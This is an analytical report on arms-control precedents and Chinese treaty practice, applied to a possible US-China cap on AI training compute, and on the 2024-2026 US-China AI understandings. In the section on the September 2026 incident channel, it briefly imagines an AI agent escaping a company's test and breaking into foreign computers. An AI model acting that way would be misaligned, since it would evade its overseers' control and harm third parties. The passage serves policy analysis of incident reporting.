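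All three treaties in the table required six months' notice of withdrawal. A government that received such a notice under an AI treaty would need to know immediately whether the other party had already begun a training run above the cap. If the inspectors had left, it would have to assume that the other party had done so.

### Expiry and the reported handshake

New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021, so they could not extend it again in 2026. On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to the numerical limits for another year. The White House press secretary said this sounded "pretty good", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, and in October Trump said it sounded "like a good idea", the German broadcaster DW reported. Washington did not formally reply. The *Statement of the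 Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), issued the day before the treaty expired, said Washington had deliberately left the offer unanswered. The ministry considered both countries free of "any obligations or symmetrical declarations" under the treaty.

The American under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, told a conference in Geneva that the treaty could not legally be extended further (DiNanno (2026), in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State*). That was true, but it did not address Putin's offer of a political commitment outside the treaty. DiNanno's other reasons better explain the American position. He complained that New START left out Russia's tactical weapons and did nothing about China's growing arsenal (Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

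An informal deal may have existed for a time. On the day New START expired, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner had negotiated one in Abu Dhabi during talks on Ukraine. Both sides would observe the limits for at least six months while they discussed a new treaty. An American official called it "a handshake" deal. The State Department's arms control officials took no active part, and two of Axios' sources said both presidents still had to approve the plan.

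Officials' public statements are hard to reconcile. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed an understanding that both sides would act responsibly and start talks soon. But he also said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension", according to WSOC-TV's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start*. Free Malaysia Today's *Russia says will stick to nuclear weapons limits if US does* (2026) notes that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov's conditional promise on 11 February to respect the limits was a retreat from his ministry's statement the week before. A State Department official then denied knowing of any such deal, so only Russia has confirmed the understanding on the record, and the evidence that the United States agreed to it comes from unnamed officials.

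Even a firm understanding would have restrained the two sides less than the treaty did. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) point out that the numerical limits came without the treaty's definitions or inspections. Each side could decide for itself what counted as a deployed long-range weapon. American submarines might also return to sea with more warheads in their missiles, and Russia would have no way to know. Both countries could add warheads quickly, because their missiles carry fewer than they have room for. In 2023 Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists estimated that filling that room would roughly double each side's deployed force.

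### The declaration of November 2026

The Trump administration responded to New START by seeking a deal that included China. China has about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (Outlook India, 2026). China has refused to negotiate limits while the gap is so large.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Only the last of the four points in their declaration concerns nuclear weapons (Global Times' *Full text* (2026)). In it, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no limits or timetable. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were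 no grounds to talk about starting a formal dialogue, either with the United States alone or among the three countries (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026)).

Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, two years before they signed the INF Treaty. Its later history is discouraging. All five of the older nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's own statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will discuss arms control. Trump had told Fox News that the Chinese wanted the United States to cut 2,000 weapons in return for stopping their build-up. If Trump's account is accurate, Beijing has moved from refusing to negotiate to stating terms, though very demanding ones.

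### What ratification secured

Ratification gave New START inspectors a legal right to enter missile bases, and they used it for nine years. It is less clear whether ratification made either side keep to the limits. Critics cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) thought Russia would probably have reduced its forces without a treaty. Both governments also stayed at or near the limits after 2023, when most of the treaty had stopped working.

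The Senate vote probably wasn't what kept the United States in New START throughout Trump's first term. In that term he left the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal, which the Senate had not approved as treaties, but he also left Open Skies and the INF Treaty, which it had. The INF Treaty even had more support in the Senate than New START. New START was due to expire within weeks of the end of his term, so he could let it run out. The vote also did nothing to hold Russia to the treaty, which Russia's parliament approved in 2011 and voted to suspend in 2023.

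The failure may make the next Senate vote harder to win. In February 2023, three leading Democratic senators who supported arms control with Russia warned that Moscow's compliance with New START would be "critical" to how the Senate treated any future treaty. China has no comparable record in strategic arms control because it has never accepted a limit of this kind, so senators considering a compute cap would have to judge its promises on other evidence.

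## How China makes and keeps agreements

The best evidence of how China would treat a compute cap is its treaty law and its record with other kinds of agreement. Its formal procedure looks somewhat like the American one, but the Communist Party's leaders decide before the legislature votes. China can therefore approve an agreement very quickly if they want it, or delay indefinitely if they don't.

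### Who has to agree in Beijing

China's cabinet, the State Council, concludes treaties with other countries under a constitutional provision reprinted in the NUS Centre for International Law's *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice* (2012). Under the *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018), the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature, decides whether to ratify or abandon important treaties. The committee has about 170 members and does most of the legislative work because the full congress normally meets once a year. China's president formally ratifies treaties but must follow the committee's decisions.

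The Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties, which the Standing Committee passed in 1990, provides three routes.

| Route | Which agreements | Who decides after signature |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Political treaties, such as those on peace or friendship; borders; extradition and judicial assistance; anything inconsistent with Chinese law; anything the parties agree to ratify | Standing Committee |
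| Approval | Other agreements, if the State Council's rules or the parties require approval | State Council |
| Filing | The rest | Nobody; the ministry responsible files or registers the text |

A compute cap does not clearly belong to any of the listed subjects. The United States and China could settle the matter by stating in the text that both must ratify it. Without such a clause, Chinese leaders could call the cap a political treaty and send it to the Standing Committee, or treat it as an ordinary agreement that needs only the State Council's approval. If the two governments later wanted a narrow technical agreement, for example on the format of reports about training runs, two ministries could sign it, but a Chinese ministry must first refer anything of major importance to the State Council.

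The 1990 law also lets the State Council decide on its own to "accept" a treaty with many parties, if the treaty allows acceptance. China could have joined the Paris Agreement by acceptance, as the United States did, but chose to ratify it.

Regulations in force since January 2023 require ministries to report treaties involving vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before China concludes them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). The 1990 law leaves out this step, but it was probably not new, since the government said it had based the rules on previous practice. The regulations also set deadlines for steps such as sending a treaty to the State Council for review, according to China Justice Observer. Government lawyers must review a text before signature and consult the justice ministry if it conflicts with Chinese law. Chinese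 negotiators should therefore know which laws would have to change by the time they sign a compute cap, while American negotiators might have to wait for Congress to tell them.

The 1990 law does not seem to be due for amendment. It is not on the Standing Committee's list of 130 legislative projects for the term ending in 2028, translated by NPC Observer, or in the committee's 2026 plan, as revised that April. These plans do not bind the committee, which can add projects the Party wants. Under the 2026 plan, officials are to research and draft legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. Such a law could eventually give Chinese regulators the power to enforce a cap, though the plan does not mention one.

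The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 was the first Chinese statute to define how treaties relate to the constitution, according to an official opinion on the draft. Under the law, treaties may not conflict with the constitution, and carrying them out may not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. A government could use the second condition to excuse almost any breach under Chinese law, but not under international law.

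### How long ratification takes

The Standing Committee approved nine treaties and important agreements in the year before March 2026, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The table shows how much the time from signature to approval can vary.

| Agreement | China signed | Standing Committee approved | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention creating an international mediation body | 30 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 4 weeks |
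| Paris Agreement | 22 April 2016 | 3 September 2016 | 4 months |
| High Seas Treaty | 20 September 2023 | 28 October 2025 | 25 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | December 1996 | Almost 4 years |
| Judicial assistance treaty with the Republic of the Congo | 5 July 2016 | 30 October 2022 | 6 years and 4 months |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) | 24 September 1996 | Not yet | 30 years so far |

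China promoted the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed) and hosts it in Hong Kong. China signed the organization's founding convention in May 2025 (IOMed 2025), and the Standing Committee ratified it at its next session (NPC Observer 2025). After Nicaragua and Venezuela also joined, the convention entered into force on 29 August (IOMed, *The Convention on the Establishment of the International Organization for Mediation*, 2025). The Standing Committee took much longer, two years from China's signature, to approve the High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in international waters (Caixin, *China Ratifies U.N. High Seas Treaty*, 2025).

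China may take a long time to ratify a treaty even when it has no doubts about it. Its treaty with the Republic of the Congo, reported in China Justice Observer's *China-Congo Bilateral Treaty on Judicial Assistance in Criminal Matters Ratified* (2022), concerned help with criminal cases and was hardly controversial, so the delay was most likely due to a lack of urgency.

China feared that other countries could use inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention to interfere in its domestic affairs, as Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, reported in 1997. In 1996, the Standing Committee decided to ratify the convention, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. But China did not hand over its instrument of ratification until 25 April 1997, the day after the US Senate's vote and the same day as the United States. Its leaders had evidently waited to see what the United States would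 do.

The test ban is a more extreme case. By 2000 the government had sent the CTBT to the Standing Committee, which has never voted on it, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still lists it as signed, with no date of ratification. A treaty this important would not have gone a quarter of a century without a vote if the Party's leaders wanted it, even though the committee does occasionally resist the government, as in 1999, when a change to the highway law failed there by one vote. The leaders probably see little reason to ratify while the United States has not, since ratification would make it more awkward for China to resume testing if the Americans did.

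The same leaders could have the Standing Committee approve a compute cap within weeks. They would more likely wait for the Senate to approve it first, so the American timetable would determine when the cap took effect.

The United States and China also made a binding agreement, the "Phase One" trade deal, without the approval of either legislature. They signed it on 15 January 2020, and it entered into force thirty days later. It covered intellectual property and financial services, among other subjects, and committed China to buy large amounts of American goods and services. A compute cap would be harder to carry out under American law, but the Phase One deal shows that Chinese procedure allows a quick executive agreement.

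### Breaches of binding agreements

The Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984 is a ratified treaty that both countries registered with the United Nations. China promised that Hong Kong would keep a high degree of autonomy and its existing way of life for fifty years after Britain handed it over in 1997. In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. In March 2021, after China restricted who could stand for election there, Britain declared China to be in ongoing non-compliance with the treaty.

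Chinese officials reject the charge. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman said that the declaration was a historical document without practical significance. Beijing also argues, more carefully, that the passages on autonomy stated China's own policy rather than a promise to Britain, and that Britain's role ended with the handover. That is hard to reconcile with the text, which states that the declaration is binding and that the policies will remain unchanged for fifty years. But the treaty provided no court to decide the question, and Britain had already lost its main source of leverage when it gave up the territory.

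China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, and in 2013 the Philippines brought a case against it under the convention over the South China Sea. In July 2016 the tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources across most of that sea. China had refused to take part and called the award null and void. It argued that the case was really about sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not cover, and about maritime boundaries, which China had excluded from arbitration in 2006. These were serious objections, but the convention lets the tribunal decide its own jurisdiction, and the tribunal had rejected most of them. The award binds China, which still does not accept it.

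Both disputes concern territory that China considers its own, and in both the other party was much weaker. A compute cap would not concern territory, and the United States could respond to a breach by resuming its own training. The cases are better evidence of what enforcement Beijing will accept. It is unlikely to let outside judges rule on its security, and the United States is no more willing. It refused to accept the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in favour of Nicaragua. A joint commission of the two governments therefore looks more realistic than a court.

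China also bought only about 58 percent of what it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021 under the Phase One trade deal, according to Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics. The pandemic and the grounding of a Boeing airliner explain some of the shortfall, but Bown had considered the targets unrealistic from the start. American officials could at least measure the shortfall, because the deal set amounts in dollars and both countries publish trade statistics.

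### The military memoranda of 2014

In November 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on two memoranda, both political commitments. In one, they promised to notify each other of major military activities, such as new defence policies. The other set rules for safe encounters between their ships, and the ministries added rules for aircraft in 2015.

The results have depended heavily on the state of relations. In August 2022 China cancelled the talks in which the two militaries review dangerous encounters, to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China blames such encounters on the number of US surveillance flights near its coast. The talks resumed in 2024, and that September China gave Washington some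 notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific.

The arrangement survived, but it worked worst when the risk of an accident was highest. China could just as easily stop reporting training runs during a crisis over Taiwan. American officials would then have to decide whether China had stopped as a diplomatic protest or to hide a run above the cap.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft

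On 25 September 2015, at the White House, President Xi and President Obama each promised that his government would not "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' benefit. They did not sign a treaty. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, such as stealing military technology for military use.

Xi had reasons to make a promise. In May 2014 the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and in the weeks before Xi's visit newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions.

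In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that successful break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. US intelligence agencies also reported in 2017 that the volume of Chinese cyber activity remained significantly lower than before the pledge.

It is less clear that the pledge caused the fall. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The indictments came just before the decline began, and public exposure had made the hackers' methods easier to recognise. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which gave him his own reasons to stop officers from hacking for private profit. FireEye could only count what it detected. If China moved the work from the army to more skilful hackers in its civilian intelligence service,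 some of the apparent drop was due to better concealment. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted intrusions at American technology and drug companies within weeks of the pledge.

The decline was already a year old when China made the pledge, so the pledge can hardly have started it, but it probably helped keep the numbers down for a while, since the decline continued afterward. By late 2018 American officials had concluded that China was breaking its promise. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said so publicly in November. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with taking part in a long hacking campaign, on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, against technology companies and the firms that manage their networks. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to gain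 from American goodwill.

Whether a theft violated the pledge depended on the hacker's motive, which an outsider can rarely prove. Negotiators of a compute cap should avoid wording that depends on motive. For example, a ban on training models "for military advantage" would be nearly impossible to check. They could instead ban training runs above a certain size, which inspectors could at least measure.

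### Why China refuses three-way nuclear limits

China objects to nuclear talks with the United States and Russia mainly because its arsenal is far smaller than theirs. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said China would gladly join if the United States came down to its level, but that he knew this would not happen. Chinese officials also point to China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and have proposed that the other nuclear powers make the same promise in a treaty.

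A country with few missiles also depends partly on its enemy not knowing where they are, so inspections weaken its security more than that of a country with thousands of warheads. American officials answer that China's forces are growing quickly and that refusing to talk lets it build without limits. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has argued that Chinese leaders also value a larger arsenal for political reasons, because they expect it to make Washington accept China as an equal.

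China agreed to limited arms control consultations with the United States in November 2023, then suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

Much of this would carry over to AI. If China still has less computing power than the United States, its officials will probably ask for American cuts or for room to catch up. They might also dislike inspections because inspectors counting the chips in Chinese data centres could find some that American export controls were meant to keep out, a problem with no nuclear equivalent. But China overcame its worries about the Chemical Weapons Convention and has let international inspectors into its chemical plants for decades, under rules that applied equally to the United States.

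### What Beijing says about American promises

Chinese officials describe China as a dependable party that has joined more than 600 international conventions and amendments, though that count is weak evidence of compliance. They say the United States habitually quits agreements, and cite its departures from the Paris Agreement, the Iran nuclear deal and the INF and Open Skies treaties. The list includes Senate-approved treaties as well as executive promises.

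China's longest experience with American executive commitments concerns Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the Reagan administration said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to the island. The next month, the State Department's legal adviser told the Senate that the communiqué stated presidential policy and created no obligation under international law. Reagan had also made the reductions conditional on China's peaceful approach to Taiwan. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to the island.

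Beijing regards the communiqué as a solemn commitment that the United States has repeatedly broken. It objects even more to the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, in which Congress provided for arms sales, and complains that Washington puts its own statutes above its international promises. In a 2012 study with the American scholar Kenneth Lieberthal, Wang Jisi, a leading scholar of the United States at Peking University, listed the arms sales among the main causes of Chinese distrust.

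Chinese negotiators therefore know that a president's promise may bind neither Congress nor the next president, but they have kept asking for such promises. Beijing still invokes the 1982 communiqué whenever Washington announces an arms sale to Taiwan, so it presumably values having a promise to quote. But Chinese leaders are unlikely to give up a large training run in exchange for such a promise.

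### What a Chinese ratification would add

Washington would learn much less from a Standing Committee vote for a compute cap than Beijing would learn from a two-thirds Senate vote, because the Party's leaders would have approved the cap before China signed it. Washington could judge whether Xi means to comply nearly as well from his own public promise as from the vote.

Ratification might matter more after Xi leaves office. He is 73, and a compute cap could outlast him even though the congress abolished the presidential term limit in 2018. His successor would then inherit a legal obligation of the state instead of Xi's personal promise. The 1990 law also requires China to leave an agreement by the same procedure it used to join, so the Standing Committee would have to vote to withdraw from a treaty it had ratified, while the State Council could end an agreement that only it had approved.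 But the committee ratified the mediation convention in four weeks and could presumably abandon a compute cap as quickly.

The larger benefit of ratification is probably domestic law. After the Standing Committee decided to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, China issued laws and regulations to carry it out. American negotiators could ask for equivalent rules before a compute cap takes effect, with penalties for developers that exceed the cap. They would learn more from watching Chinese regulators apply those rules to a large company than from the Standing Committee's vote. But senators who had just voted themselves would probably insist on both.

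## US-China understandings on AI, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, the leaders of the United States and China have reached several understandings on AI without a vote in either country. No US-China agreement on AI has gone to the US Senate or to China's Standing Committee for approval. None of the understandings appears to be legally binding, and none limits what either country may build.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

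Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They issued no joint statement, but each government wrote in its own published summary that the leaders had affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. This made it hard for either government to deny the affirmation later.

Earlier talks had achieved little. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to discuss AI formally and met in Geneva in May 2024. That meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, published by the online commentary Geopolitechs. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the results modest.

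The public record does not make clear whether the Trump administration has ever affirmed the nuclear statement. China's own accounts of the September and November 2026 summits do not repeat it. The silence may be harmless, because neither government is known to want a machine to make the decision to use nuclear weapons. But if so, the restraint comes from what each government already wants, and the statement adds little.

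### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking," according to the online magazine Domino Theory. He wanted a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. China confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

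The first session took place in September, alongside trade talks in New York and Washington. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's commerce ministry places the dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, which Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards each government published its own list of results, the White House in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The table takes the American wording from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

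| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
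| Limit on AI | None | None |

Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The difference in names does no harm in a dialogue, since both governments clearly mean the same technology, but it would matter more in a binding limit. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, so a company could argue that a limit on superintelligence does not cover its current models.

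Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is also unclear what notice each side would give the other. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, before the summit the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. An AI agent that escaped from an American company's test and broke into Chinese computers would presumably count. A company's discovery that its unreleased model could help design a dangerous virus might not, though the other government would certainly want to know about it.

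In a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also said they were establishing the direct channel for warnings, so it was apparently still unfinished more than six weeks after the summit. He suggested that later talks could cover AI agents that no one can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

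The two governments disagree about where the dialogue should lead. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called it an important pathway for global AI governance, in which Beijing wants the United Nations to have the central role. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The day after Xi's visit ended, Trump ruled out "putting on brakes", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States was ahead by a year or more and saw no reason to share technology while it led.

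The AI dialogue is also vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue will also be arguing about tariffs. China could then suspend the dialogue, as it suspended military talks in 2022 in a dispute over Taiwan.

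### The understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He presented this as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

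China's account of the meeting covers AI but not its military use. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's "safety risks" and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The fuller official version, reproduced in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), has "security risks" instead. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which could cause confusion in a bilingual agreement on AI.

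Xi's sentence is compatible with Bessent's account, but it presents human control only as something the two countries should work towards, and it could refer to civilian AI alone. Xi may well have agreed to more in private. Foreign Minister Wang Yi has also reported an agreement that is missing from the published lists, including his own ministry's list of eight results. In September he said the two leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

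### Legal form

All these understandings look like political commitments. The governments used no language of legal obligation, and most of the wording is too general to bind anyone.

| Understanding | How the governments recorded it | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | Separate written summaries that match | Political commitment |
| Government talks on AI, May 2026 | Separate statements by officials | Political commitment to meet |
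| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Separate written lists that nearly match | Political commitment on procedure |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication, promised in September 2026 | An announcement that the two militaries will conclude it | None until a text exists |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's spoken account | Oral political commitment, if China accepts that it made one |

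The November understanding was never written down, but it could still be legally binding, because governments can make binding agreements orally. American law allows for oral international agreements, and the Case-Zablocki Act requires officials to put their substance in writing.

The act may not require the same for non-binding oral commitments, a gap the Congressional Research Service identified in September 2026, two months before the Shenzhen meeting. The act's definition of a reportable non-binding instrument is arguably wide enough to include spoken ones. But Congress wrote an explicit rule for oral agreements and not for oral non-binding instruments, and under some Supreme Court decisions a court might conclude that the omission was deliberate. The State Department's regulations cover oral agreements but not non-binding oral commitments.

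A written version of the November understanding would probably qualify for reporting. The criteria in the State Department's regulations include whether an instrument matters to relations with another country and whether it interests Congress or the public. The exemption for the Defense Department's instruments could still apply, since the armed forces would have to carry out the promise. But the State Department reported an earlier multilateral understanding on military AI, so the subject alone does not seem to rule out reporting.

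A leader of either foreign affairs committee could ask for the text, as one did over El Salvador, but the department could answer that it has no document to send. Congress could prevent this by requiring that oral political commitments also be put in writing, an option the Congressional Research Service raises.

Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the understanding on television, so its main problem is the lack of agreed wording, not secrecy. The next president will have no text to keep or reject, and the officers who buy and use military AI have none to follow. China can quote the 1982 communiqué when it objects to American arms sales to Taiwan, but if China deployed an autonomous weapon, American officials could quote only Xi's general remark about human control and Bessent's statement.

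### What the understanding would require

Bessent described the understanding in three ways in the same interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These versions would restrict very different things. The first would cover a single drone that picks its own target. It might also cover the guns that both navies use against incoming missiles, which can fire automatically because a person would react too slowly. The third would cover only the start of an operation, so a general could order an attack and leave every later choice of target to software. It would include the use of nuclear weapons, which the 2024 statement already covers.

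The word "major" is hard to apply too. A blockade of Taiwan would surely qualify, even if nobody fired a shot. A cyberattack that shut down part of a power grid could do more damage than an air strike, but a government might not call it a military action at all. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe a person who spends an hour on one decision or one who approves a hundred targets in a minute. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

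Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to decide faster so they can act before an enemy does. He expects that, unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations, so a vague rule would fail even if no one decided to break it.

A deliberate breach would be almost as hard to detect. From outside, an attack ordered by software looks the same as one ordered by an officer. Records from inside the command system might show the difference, but no military would let a rival read them, because they would also reveal how it plans to fight. Even with the records, investigators could disagree about whether an officer who approved a recommendation in two seconds had made a decision. Hacking that broke the 2015 cyber pledge at least left traces on the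 victim's computers, while breaking the military AI understanding might leave evidence only on the attacker's side.

Neither side appears to have given anything up, either. Neither announced that it would cancel or change a weapon. Bessent said the understanding would not affect the competition over AI, and the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports three days before the summit. A strict version would slow both militaries by keeping a person in each decision, but the loose version requires almost no concession, since both presidents presumably want to decide for themselves when to start a war.

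### First steps or substitutes for limits

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues for a modest exchange of technical practices with no negotiated text, whereas supporters of such statements think the alternative to them is silence. The exchange would cover only shared problems such as cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and would exclude export controls. The paper also recommends that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts, because the 2024 Geneva meeting stalled.

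A commentary from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reaches a similar conclusion about military AI. It describes transparency about nuclear weapons as unrealistic for now, because the US and China trust each other too little and verification is too hard. It therefore recommends deepening the principles they already share.

The joint experiments behind the Threshold Test Ban Treaty give this view some support. If American and Chinese experts compared how they test advanced models, they could likewise begin to settle what a future limit would measure. This exchange seems the most useful part of the 2026 understandings, and it needs neither a treaty nor a new law. But China's account of the Shenzhen summit does not mention a session of the dialogue, although the September texts had promised one for November.

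The opposing worry is that summit statements give leaders something to announce in place of a limit. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, urged the two governments to use the September talks to discuss the pace of frontier AI development. The lists published after the summit contain nothing on this. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they grew 64-fold in the two years between the Lima and Shenzhen meetings. Over the same period, the understandings came to cover more military decisions but became less precise, and the governments went from recording them in matching written summaries to describing them in one official's interview.

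So far the statements have probably not taken the place of a limit on AI, since Trump opposes one anyway. At the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, he rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. They would be more likely to do so if Congress became more willing to act. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. An administration that wanted to resist such demands could cite its dialogue with China as evidence that it was already handling the danger.

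Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for US-China relations, and The Straits Times expects them to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could include the military AI understanding in that plan, in matching English and Chinese texts, with a short list of decisions that a person must make. It would still be a political commitment that neither side could verify, but both governments would have published the same promise.

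## AI treaties, signed and proposed

Other governments and private researchers have produced more written agreements and proposals on AI than Washington and Beijing have. One binding treaty on AI exists, but it sets no caps. Researchers have drafted treaties that would restrict AI training, and in September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries called for stronger control of frontier models.

### The Council of Europe convention

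The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* calls it the first legally binding treaty specifically on governing AI. The United States signed it under President Biden but has not become a party to it. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed.

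The Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have consented to be bound. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament voted 455 to 101 in favour. The EU counts as one of the five signatories but is not a Council member. Its 27 member states are leaving ratification to the EU, so in practice the three Council members must come from the other 19. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's table of parties, gives no date of entry into force. The convention therefore still seems not to be in force more than two years after it opened for signature, although no single state can block it. The delay looks more like a lack of urgency than opposition.

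The preamble bases the convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the convention's duties follow from these (Council of Europe, 2024). For example, governments must give people a way to challenge decisions that AI systems make about them. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. This exemption would cover most frontier training runs, since companies train models before releasing them. Each government must consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI, but it makes that decision itself.

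Governments that join the Council of Europe's AI convention can also choose how to apply it to companies. Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* records that Norway applies the convention's main obligations to private actors, while Ukraine promises "other appropriate" measures instead. The convention would not require the United States or China to stop any training runs, even if both joined.

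### A draft ban on superintelligence

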